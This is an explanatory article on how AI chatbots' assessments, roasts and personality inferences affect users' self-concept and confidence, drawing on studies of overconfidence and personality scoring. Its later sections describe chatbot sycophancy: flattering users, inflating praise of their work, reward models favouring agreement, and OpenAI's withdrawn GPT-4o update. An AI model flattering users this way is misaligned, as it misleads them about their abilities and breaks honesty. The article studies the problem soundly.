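# How feedback and critique from AI chatbots affect users' self-perception and confidence

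## Self-perception, confidence and what a chatbot's feedback can change

People often ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about themselves. They ask a chatbot to interview them and name their strengths, list their blind spots, or grade an essay. Some ask it to "roast" them, which means insulting them for comic effect with material from earlier conversations. The chatbot replies with an assessment, which is a description or judgement of the user's traits, abilities or work. An assessment can change how people see themselves, how sure they are of their opinions and what they do next, but one of these can change without the others. For example, a user may feel better but be no more certain of their opinions, and a user who does become more certain may not be right more often.

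In *Finding the thread* (Applying prompts to GenAI/LLMs, 16 November 2026), a blog post, a professional in mid-to-late career describes uploading a CV to Claude and asking for a "golden thread" to support an application for a certain type of role. The prompt told Claude to ask its questions one at a time. Claude asked about several things that such a role would normally call for, all of which the author had done but left off the CV.

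Kumar (2026), in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*, reported on 4 December that users were asking ChatGPT to roast them and sharing screenshots of its jokes about their careers, habits and relationships. The trend dates back to at least June, when Tom's Guide published *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt* (2026). In that article, Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT for a brutally honest account of what held her back, and recognised doubts she already had in the reply. She then told it to label each criticism a fact, an assumption or a cognitive distortion (a habitual error of thinking, such as taking one disappointing result as proof of long-term failure) and to give evidence for and against. ChatGPT labelled many of the criticisms that had felt true to her as assumptions. Because it based both the criticisms and the labels on the same conversations, Caswell's relief is better evidence of how she felt than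 of what she is like.

### From the interview to a change in behaviour

Such a session has six steps. The chatbot interviews the user or draws on old conversations instead. It infers traits from what the user said and puts them into words. The user accepts, doubts or rejects the description. The user's view of themselves may then change, and their behaviour may change after that.

The journalist Elton Jones went through all six in Tom's Guide's *I used ChatGPT to discover my hidden strengths*. He told ChatGPT to act as a strengths coach and behavioural psychologist, ask him 15 questions about his work, hobbies and relationships, and then identify ten strengths he might be overlooking, with evidence from his answers. When he mentioned an interview series he had created about rising gaming creators, ChatGPT inferred a strength it labelled "Talent Spotting". It said his blind spot was that the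 skill came so easily to him that he might not realise how "rare" it was. Jones found the list eye-opening. He writes that he now shows off his successes more in public and has taken up the idea of a recurring column.

Jones may well be good at spotting talent, but he couldn't tell from this session. The prompt asked for ten strengths, so the chatbot was likely to list ten whatever Jones answered, and all its evidence came from him. The blind spot is a second compliment. The word "rare" compares him with other people, but the interview collected no information about them.

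Feedback can change what people do even when they only partly accept it. In TechRadar's *I tried letting ChatGPT roast me*, Eric Hal Schwartz only half accepted ChatGPT's portrait of him. It mocked his appetite for systems to organise his life, and he suspected that this impression came from the way he tests its features for his job. He still went back to an abandoned bookbinding project. A chatbot can also change how users see themselves without assessing them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found that after personal conversations users' beliefs about themselves had moved towards the traits the chatbot displayed. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. By responding to certain points, asking questions and offering interpretations, a chatbot can take the place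 of another person in shaping the story users tell about themselves.

### Self-concept, self-esteem and self-efficacy

Researchers in this area use the word "self" loosely. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, identified six framings of it. Psychologists have narrower terms.

Self-concept is what a person believes about their own traits and abilities, such as "I am diligent" or "I am good at maths". Noba's *Self Efficacy* defines self-esteem as how much people like themselves and think themselves worthwhile. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. As a rule of thumb, the US National Cancer Institute's *Self-Efficacy* suggests wording questionnaire items as "I am certain that I can do xx, even if yy", where yy is some obstacle. Because self-efficacy is specific to a task, the same person can have high self-efficacy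 for running half an hour and low self-efficacy for refusing a drink.

Suppose an accountant who writes short stories at weekends asks a chatbot to grade one, and it replies that the plot works but the dialogue does not. She now doubts that she can finish a publishable story by spring, so her self-efficacy for that task has dropped. She still thinks of herself as imaginative, which is part of her self-concept, and her self-esteem is unchanged. Maddux explains in *Self Efficacy* that people's beliefs about what they can do in a domain affect their self-esteem only in proportion to the importance they place on that domain. The same grade might have hurt her self-esteem much more if she had left her job to write.

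Feedback from people can change some of these measures. In the Korean study *Effects of an examiner's positive and negative feedback on self-assessment*, 58 students who received positive feedback averaged 42.0 on a self-efficacy scale, against 37.8 for 52 students who received negative feedback. Their positive emotion scores differed more sharply, at 14.3 against 9.6. The two groups differed in age and in some scores at the outset. The researchers adjusted for this, but the comparison is still weaker than a randomised trial would be.

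Praise that raises people's self-efficacy may not improve their performance. The experiment *Well Done!* gave people doing mental arithmetic positive feedback on how they compared with others. The feedback raised their self-efficacy, which in turn had a positive effect on how much they solved and how well. Yet the feedback had no overall effect on performance, possibly because something else about the praise offset this gain. Judging whether people's new beliefs about their ability are more accurate than their old ones also requires a score to compare them with.

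### Three forms of overconfidence

A low score on a chatbot's quiz can suggest that a user was too confident. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to test me on 5 things* reports that the writer's confidence had been "wildly misplaced". However, *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had been using the word "overconfidence" for three different errors.

Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is:

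overestimation = believed own score − actual own score

Overplacement is ranking oneself higher against others than the facts support:

overplacement = (believed own score − believed score of others) − (actual own score − actual score of others)

The second bracket subtracts the person's actual lead over the others, so that people who correctly believe they did better aren't counted as overplacing themselves. Someone who thinks they beat the others by two points, and did, has an overplacement of zero.

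Overprecision is being more certain of one's beliefs than their accuracy supports. Moore and Healy define it by the spread of a person's beliefs: someone who is overprecise considers too narrow a range of possible answers. A common test asks people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value, and then counts how many do. The error is easy to express as a subtraction:

overprecision = stated confidence − hit rate

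Suppose someone expects to get 8 answers right on a ten-question quiz and gets 6. They have overestimated their score by 2 points. They also guess that the average score is 5, when it is 6. They thought they were 3 points above average but were exactly average, so they have overplaced themselves by 3 points. Suppose they then answer a series of numerical questions with ranges, each of which they are 90% sure contains the right answer. If 60% of the ranges do, they are overprecise by 30 percentage points.

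Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. People can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, and says they are 50% sure each time, is perfectly calibrated if they get half of them right.

The three errors do not rise and fall together, so a researcher cannot measure one and infer the others. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, and paid them for accurate guesses about their own score and that of a randomly selected earlier participant. The averages below come from guesses made right after each quiz, before anyone saw the answers.

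| Quiz | Actual own score | Believed own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people thought they had done better than they had, but also thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people finish a quiz with a rough idea of their own score and an even rougher idea of other people's. A sensible guess then falls between the score they expected beforehand (5.36 on average) and the score they would guess from how the quiz felt. After a hard quiz, the earlier expectation raises their guesses about their own scores, and raises their guesses about others' scores more because they have less information about them.

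Participants were overprecise at every level of difficulty, meaning that their confidence in their guesses exceeded their accuracy. Across all guesses, they were 90.5% confident that their ranges contained the true score, but the ranges contained it 73.1% of the time.

After each round, participants in this experiment also saw their own score, the other person's score and their percentile rank. Even with such good feedback, their errors in estimating their own scores did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. Moore and Healy had expected this because, in their view, people were already making reasonable guesses from poor information. People who know their score on the last quiz still know little about how hard the next one will be.

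Their model also suggests that a grader who is generous to everybody could lead each student to overestimate how she compares with the others, although they did not test this. For example, ten students might each expect 6 out of 10 for an essay and get 8 from a chatbot. A student who sees only her own grade will put some of the difference down to easy marking and some to her own merit, so she might guess that the others got 7. If all ten reason this way, each will wrongly believe she is a point ahead of the rest.

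### The better-than-average effect

Most people rate themselves above average on desirable traits, a tendency psychologists call the better-than-average effect. Collins gives two examples in *Overconfident about overconfidence*: 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average, and 25% of high school seniors believe they are in the top 1% for getting along with others.

Most people in a group can be above average. If nine people score 7 and one scores 0, the average is 6.3 and nine of the ten are above it. But no more than half can be above the median, the middle score. If the drivers were comparing themselves with the median, at least 43 of the 93 in every 100 who rated themselves above it were wrong. Among the seniors who placed themselves in the top 1%, the share who were wrong was higher, at least 24 in every 25.

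These sums show that many people are mistaken, but not which ones. A driver who rates herself above average may be right. Determining whether she is overconfident requires knowing how well she and others drive, and surveys of self-ratings seldom include either. People also underrate themselves, particularly at tasks everyone finds hard. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people put themselves below the median at juggling and riding a unicycle, and one in which the average participant estimated a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon.

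A chatbot that raises someone's opinion of themselves may be correcting an error. The Claude user whose CV left out relevant experience had reason to rate their own case more highly. One person's ratings before and after a conversation will rarely show whether the chatbot made such a correction. Experiments provide better evidence because random assignment makes the groups about equally able at the start. If one group then rates itself higher, a difference in ability is unlikely to be the reason. One such experiment measured better-than-average self-ratings after conversations with flattering chatbots.

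### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. In the simplest case, a user says that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees.

Social sycophancy, a term from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), means affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, whereas simpler sycophancy affirms a factual claim. A model can do this even by disagreeing, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model gives them the reassurance they hoped for by saying they didn't.

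Personal questions cannot be checked against a known answer, as a question about the capital of France can. Cheng and colleagues point out that this makes social sycophancy hard for users and developers to recognise in a single reply. Jones had the same difficulty with "Talent Spotting". He could check that he had created the interview series, but he could not check from the conversation whether his skill was rare, and the opinion of a model whose training favours replies that users like is poor evidence that it was.

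## How a chatbot assesses a person from an interview, and how accurate it is

Researchers can check a chatbot's assessments better than a single user like Elton Jones can, because they can give many people the same kind of interview and compare the results with other information about them. In most studies, though, that information is people's own opinions of themselves.

### The steps of an interview

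In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) print the full instructions they gave their interviewer, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They told it to act as a "deep persona interviewer" and understand the participant as completely as possible, including their fears, values and blind spots.

The model begins by writing ten open questions, one on each of ten topics: priorities, decision-making, fears, self-awareness and blind spots, coping with stress, relationships, compromises between values, identity, emotions, and the person's life story. The topics are the same for every participant, but the wording varies. Each question must invite a concrete story, so the model could ask about a time when a friend's opinion of you surprised you, but not "Are you self-aware?"

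After reading all ten answers, the model picks out three to five points that seem unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or highly characteristic, and asks a follow-up question about each, quoting the participant's own words where it can. The instructions forbid any analysis or labels before these follow-up questions, so participants answer the first ten questions without seeing any interpretation of their answers. Finally, the model writes a summary of the person, topic by topic. Participants typed their answers, and a session took about an hour.

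This interview is more careful than most users will get. Jones's prompt called for ten strengths, whereas this one sets no quota and includes an instruction to look for inconsistencies.

### What an hour of questions left out

Su and colleagues tested whether a model could use such an interview to predict a person's decisions. After the interview, 46 adults, most in their twenties, answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to respond to a friend who keeps cancelling plans. GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of their interview. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5 answer the dilemmas with no information about the person, and calculated how often each person's answer matched the most common answer among the other participants.

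| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the others | 40.7% |
| Full interview | 40.0% |
| Ten core answers only | 39.5% |
| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The interviewer's summary only | 38.8% |

The interview made no reliable difference to accuracy, and the margins of error allow for a gain of at most a few percentage points. Tailoring the follow-up questions did not help either. Twenty-six participants also answered four fixed questions, one of which asked for a principle they usually follow and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones.

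A newer model would probably not do much better, because the interviews rarely contained the information needed. Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the participant's choice from the other options. In a second check, Claude saw the transcripts and the dilemmas but not the answers or the predictions. It found relevant evidence in about half of the cases, and the option this evidence favoured was the participant's actual choice only 35% of the time. Choosing the most common answer would have been more accurate, at 48% in the same cases.

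The researchers conclude that interviews of this kind elicit a person's traits but not their decision policies, meaning what settles a particular trade-off for them. For example, someone might say she values loyalty and honesty and tell a good story about each, but the interviewer still wouldn't know whether she would lie if a friend asked her to cover for him.

The evidence that the interviews fail to capture decision policies is stronger than the evidence that they capture traits. With the follow-up answers, GPT-5 got better at guessing participants' results on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. Given two guesses per person, it was right for 33% of participants from the core answers alone and for 54% from the core and follow-up answers together. But it hardly improved on the Big Five, the traits that personality researchers use most: openness,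 conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress). It placed people in the correct half of the scale 60% of the time without the follow-ups and 62% with them, while chance would give 50%.

Some of the interviewer's errors may also arise because participants had no stable policy for an interview to find. Ten of the dilemmas formed five pairs, each posing the same trade-off in two different scenarios, and participants took the same side both times in only 33% of pairs, even within a single session.

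An assessment based on a user's old conversations may not make up for these gaps, even with months of material. One of the researchers tested an assistant that had built up months of memories about them. It predicted 39% of their answers, compared with 63% for GPT-5 with the interview and 50% for GPT-5 with no information. This is only weak evidence, because the test involved one person and the assistant had come across some of the study's materials.

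### How closely the scores match people's self-ratings

Most research on accuracy concerns traits, not decisions. Typically, a model scores each person on the Big Five personality traits, the person fills in a questionnaire on the same traits, and researchers correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

In an early study in 2023, Jinyan Fan and colleagues at Auburn University had 1,444 students talk with a commercial chatbot. In Auburn University's *Auburn professor's research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one's personality*, Fan concludes that a chatbot can infer personality "pretty well". He also argues that a chatbot interview would be harder to fake than a questionnaire, because people don't know which features of their language affect the score. PsyPost's *Understanding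 ourselves through AI* (2024) lists limits of the study, including that the chatbot's questions were not designed to probe personality and that scores could not always be traced to a psychological concept.

General-purpose chatbots have since made such tests easier to run. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tartu had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chatbot's questions never named a trait. To learn about agreeableness, for example, it asked about the last time someone had wanted a favour. Another model then scored each person from all their conversations. Afterwards, each person filled in a standard 50-item questionnaire.

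The correlations were 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness. Even the highest of these leaves about two-thirds of the variation in self-ratings unexplained. The average scores for agreeableness and extraversion also differed between the chatbot and the questionnaire. Extraversion could still have the highest correlation because correlation ignores such shifts. A chatbot that scored everybody exactly ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the questionnaire. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for the other three traits, but this is too strong because a study of 33 people can easily miss a real difference, as they acknowledge for conscientiousness.

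These correlations look better when compared with those of human interviewers. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, cites a Swiss study in which trained interviewers' ratings correlated with job candidates' self-ratings at 0.18 to 0.45, depending on the trait.

A chatbot may not need to ask about personality to assess it. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models transcripts of people speaking their thoughts aloud or keeping daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with self-ratings about as well as, or better than, benchmarks from earlier research, including how well other people's ratings of a person match that person's own. The average of all seven models agreed best. The University of Michigan's article *Say what's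 on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that the study had more than 160 participants and that the models often matched self-ratings better than friends or family do. The article explains that the researchers did not test this directly. They did not collect ratings from the participants' friends and relatives, so the comparison is with typical figures from other studies.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a similar method in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5 mini the transcripts of 518 interviews, which averaged nearly 3,000 words. The model's ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.158 at best, for conscientiousness, and slightly negatively for extraversion. The researchers suggest that people may reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer an interviewer's prompts, which in this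 study were mostly about stressful experiences. The study also used a ten-item questionnaire, which is a noisy measure, and a single small model.

Zhu and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, which meant training it further on four-fifths of the transcripts, paired with the participants' self-ratings. On the remaining transcripts, the correlation reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, but stayed close to zero for openness. Some of this gain may have come from recognising which group a person belonged to, rather than from insight into the individual. The interviews came from five earlier studies of groups such as firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and each study used its own questions. If the groups' average scores differed, identifying a person's group would have improved the model's predictions.

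*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that models without special training did worst and that agreement rose with customisation. The chatbots ordinary users talk to have had no such training, so the relevant results for them come from models that received only a prompt. These results range from almost no agreement in Zhu's interviews to moderate agreement in Tartu.

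### Typed answers and spoken ones

Sylvara and colleagues compared job interviews conducted by a chatbot with those conducted by humans. The human interviews came from the Swiss study, in which 203 working adults answered 15 questions in a simulated selection interview. The chatbot asked 130 American students and 88 American workers the same questions. Spoken answers to the human interviewers averaged 166 words, while typed answers to the chatbot averaged 48.

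The typed answers may have been shorter because typing takes more effort than talking and speech contains filler words. The Swiss participants may also have tried harder, since they were practising for real applications and received detailed feedback. The chatbot's failure to ask follow-up questions cannot explain the gap, because the human interviewers were also told not to ask any. Shorter answers give any rater less to judge. When trained people rated extraversion from the typed answers, their ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.19 for students and 0.28 for workers, compared with 0.45 in the Swiss interviews. For agreeableness, the correlations were higher for the typed answers (0.29 and 0.36) than for the Swiss interviews (0.18), so the shorter answers did not make every trait harder to judge.

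A second problem, which affects lists of strengths and weaknesses more directly, is that people who scored high on one trait tended to score high on others. Scores like these may distinguish people who made a good impression from people who made a poor one. They are less useful for telling someone that they are diligent but hard to get along with, which is the kind of contrast users hope for when they ask about their strengths and weaknesses.

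### Why agreement with self-ratings is a weak test

All the correlations so far measure how well a score matches what people think of themselves. If people are wrong about themselves, a chatbot that repeats their mistake will count as accurate.

Suppose a team leader believes she is a good listener, but her colleagues find that she constantly interrupts. On a questionnaire, she rates her own agreeableness at 4.6 out of 5. Her colleagues, who know her well and judge her accurately, would rate her 2.8. In an interview, she tells a true story about staying late one evening to hear out a worried trainee. One chatbot takes the story at face value and scores her at 4.5. Another scores her at 3.0 because she does most of the talking in every story she tells.

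| | Score | Error against her self-rating | Error against her colleagues' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Second chatbot | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The first chatbot would score higher in a study that relied on self-ratings. The second chatbot's discovery, the only point in either assessment that the team leader did not already believe, would count as a mistake.

Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that validation is "inherently circular" because nobody can observe true personality directly. Zhu and colleagues point out that self-reports partly reflect people's self-concept, so their models predict self-ratings rather than measure personality itself. Fine-tuning makes validation more circular, since the model is trained on self-ratings and then tested against them. Fan's point about faking doesn't solve the problem, because the team leader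 sincerely believes what she tells the chatbot.

The interview could also have influenced the questionnaire answers, because everyone in the Tartu study talked to the chatbot first. Li and colleagues found that personal conversations can move people's self-concept towards the traits a chatbot displays, so some of the agreement between the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's might come from the conversation itself. The Tartu researchers did not test for this. Users' own judgments of accuracy can't settle the question either, because the Tartu participants rated both profiles about equally accurate, even for the two traits on which the average scores differed.

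Self-ratings still have some connection with how people live, since some of the scores that match them also predict other things about a person.

### Tests against other evidence

Grades are one of the better tests of a chatbot's accuracy because students do not grade themselves. Sylvara and colleagues reported that the Auburn chatbot's scores helped predict academic performance even after they controlled for college admission tests and self-rated personality. The scores therefore contained information that was not in the students' own ratings. Wright and colleagues also found that their models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, including whether people had received a diagnosis, which involves a clinician's judgement as well as the person's own.

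The employment study is of limited help here because participants reported their own behaviour and job performance. A language model's scores for agreeableness explained an extra 4% of the variation among students, and 8% among workers, in how often they did things like helping new colleagues. But someone with an inflated view of their own helpfulness could overstate it in both the interview and the outcome measure. The scores did not improve the prediction of job performance. Sylvara and colleagues recommend that future studies collect reports from supervisors, and they cite research in which other people's ratings of a person predicted outcomes better than the person's own did.

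The model in that study agreed closely with human raters, with average correlations of 0.68 for students and 0.73 for workers. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* similarly compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human annotators on the simulated interviews of 685 people. Such results show that a model can assess an interview much as a person would. But the human raters also had only the interview, so they would be as likely as the model to miss whatever the speaker left out. Comparing the model's ratings with those of colleagues who have worked with the person for years would be a harder test.

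*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested how well an AI system could predict which photographs a person would like. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude then interviewed each of them about their taste, with 35 questions in all. The system used the interview and 255 of the person's ratings to predict their ratings of the other 45 photographs. Its predictions were more accurate than those of other participants who had studied the same material. They were also closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave when they rated the photographs again more than two weeks later.

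The interview improved the system's predictions far less than the person's ratings of hundreds of photographs did. A model that learned only from the photographs and ratings had an average error of 0.561 points, compared with 0.549 for the full system, an improvement of 2.3%. When Abe and colleagues removed the interview's 35 questions about taste from the full system, the error rose by only 0.003 points, to 0.552. Both the full system and the photograph-only model beat the best human predictor for 22 of the 30 people.

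### What an interview can reveal about strengths and weaknesses

Sylvara and colleagues use the psychologist David Funder's theory to explain when one person can judge another accurately. The relevant behaviour has to be available to the judge, who must then detect it and use it properly. Language models seem fairly good at detecting and using it, given how closely they agree with human readers. In an interview, the difficulty starts with availability, because the only behaviour available is what the person remembers and chooses to tell.

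That is often enough to find a strength the person has overlooked or left out, as Claude's questions did for the user with the incomplete CV. An interview can also give a rough idea of how people rate themselves on broad traits and what they say they value.

An interview cannot establish how good someone is at something. A chatbot could judge the dialogue of the accountant who writes short stories from a single story, but not from an hour of her talking about it. An interview also cannot show that a skill is rare, as Jones's session illustrated. The dilemmas showed that a person's stated values are a poor guide to what they will choose when two of those values conflict.

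Weaknesses are harder to find than strengths, especially blind spots. People cannot report their own blind spots, so a chatbot has to infer them from inconsistencies in their account. For example, someone might say he is happy to delegate and then tell three stories in which he redid a colleague's work. The protocol's instruction to follow up on inconsistent answers gives a chatbot a fair chance of catching this. It has no such chance if he omits those stories or makes redoing the work sound necessary. Written feedback from his colleagues could supply what his account leaves out, if he shared it with the chatbot. The chatbot would then have the evidence for an unwelcome assessment, but its training may still bias it towards a kinder one.

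## Why chatbot assessments lean towards praise

Chatbots flatter users partly because companies train them on which replies people prefer, and people like to hear that they are right. But research published in October 2026 suggests that raters favour agreement only slightly, and that other parts of training contribute too. The wording of a request can also change a chatbot's assessment of the same work.

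### How preference training rewards praise

Developers first train a language model to predict text in a huge collection of documents. They then train it on examples of good replies, and after that on raters' preferences. Raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which reply a rater would pick. The chatbot then writes new replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If raters slightly favor replies that praise work more than it deserves, the preference model can learn to score those replies higher, and the chatbot can learn to overpraise as a result.

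Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in 15,000 pairs of replies that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic the replies were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice:

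P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if reply A shows more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are level. The weight α is how much raters care about that feature, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. If two replies are level on every feature, the total is 0 and the probability is 50%.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters chose, but raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability that raters would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points.

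The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 also favored agreement in some cases and correction in others. Sharma and colleagues tested it on replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Claude 2's tendency to adjust feedback to the user's tastes grew during preference training, but some sycophancy was present beforehand, so this training cannot be the only cause.

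### How strongly raters favour agreement

Agreement is often the right response. If a user says her essay has a clear structure, and it does, a rater should prefer the reply that agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases that needed correction. The researchers, most of them at Meta, scored how agreeable each reply was in three collections of human preferences.

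| Collection | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred more agreeable replies in all three collections, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, though only slightly in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. This preference was often strongest when the user was right. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, raters preferred the more agreeable reply by 15.1 points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot Arena. When users made unsupported claims about their own character or abilities, raters preferred the less agreeable reply by 7.7 points in Community Alignment, the only collection with enough of these claims to analyse.

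This weakens the idea that people simply teach chatbots to flatter them. But a model rewarded for agreeing in thousands of cases where agreement was deserved may learn to agree in general. Raters also often judge replies to someone else's message, and people may be less even-handed about replies to their own. Cheng and colleagues found that users preferred chatbots that validated them, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

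AI models now do some of the rating, and their instructions can introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness criteria rewarded replies to users that "validate their views" and penalised replies that challenged them. The researchers then trained a small model on the resulting marks. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the 20 chosen values, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to cause problems. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can produce flattery, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

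Some deference seems to come from the text that models first learn to predict. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they largely kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the versions with later training changed their answers after that objection more often than the text-prediction models they were built from.

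A user who disputes a low grade makes the same kind of objection. If the chatbot then raises the grade, it may be responding to the user's argument or only to being contradicted. In Yao's tests, when the objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

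The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

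The checks before release had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but users can like a model because it flatters them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' approval.

### "I wrote this" and other changes of wording

Training makes chatbots tend to please users, and a user's request often reveals what would please them. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this with comments on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They asked five AI assistants to comment on each text with no hint of the user's opinion. Then they asked again, adding a sentence such as "I wrote the poem", "I did not write the poem", "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem". They used GPT-4 to judge whether the new comments were more positive.

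The assistants tended to give more positive feedback when users said they had written or liked the text, and more negative feedback when users said they disliked it. The text itself was the same, so the added sentence caused the difference. The experiment tested models from 2023 and measured how often feedback became more positive, but not by how much.

Authorship labels can also change the scores an AI judge gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical work 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to themselves than when the label named another source. Who had actually produced the work made no significant difference. The experiment tested how models score work they are told is their own, not work they are told is the user's.

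A statement invites more agreement than a question, even when the user doesn't claim authorship. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored higher by 24% of the scale. Scores rose further when the user expressed belief or conviction, and "I believe" drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

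By the same logic, a user who writes "I'm convinced this is my best story" should get a kinder assessment than one who asks "How good is this story?", but Dubois and colleagues did not test opinions about a user's own work.

### Hearing only one side

An interview gives a chatbot many more hints about the user's views and feelings than a single sentence does. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a chatbot's sycophancy usually appears only after the user has made a view or feeling explicit. In an hour of personal questions, a user expresses dozens of them. Nobody else is present to object, either. If a manager told the team leader in a meeting that she listens well, the colleagues she interrupts might at least show that they disagreed.

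Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). One of the classifier's criteria was whether Claude's praise was in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas.

In conversations about relationships, Claude often hears only the user's side. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* quotes Anthropic's examples of what triggered sycophantic replies, including criticism of Claude's first assessment and "a flood of one-sided detail". According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*, Anthropic thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral when a user pushes back and it has heard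 only one side.

Even an impartial interviewer can misjudge someone after hearing only one side of a story. Sycophancy adds a further error when a chatbot has reason to doubt the user's story but praises them anyway.

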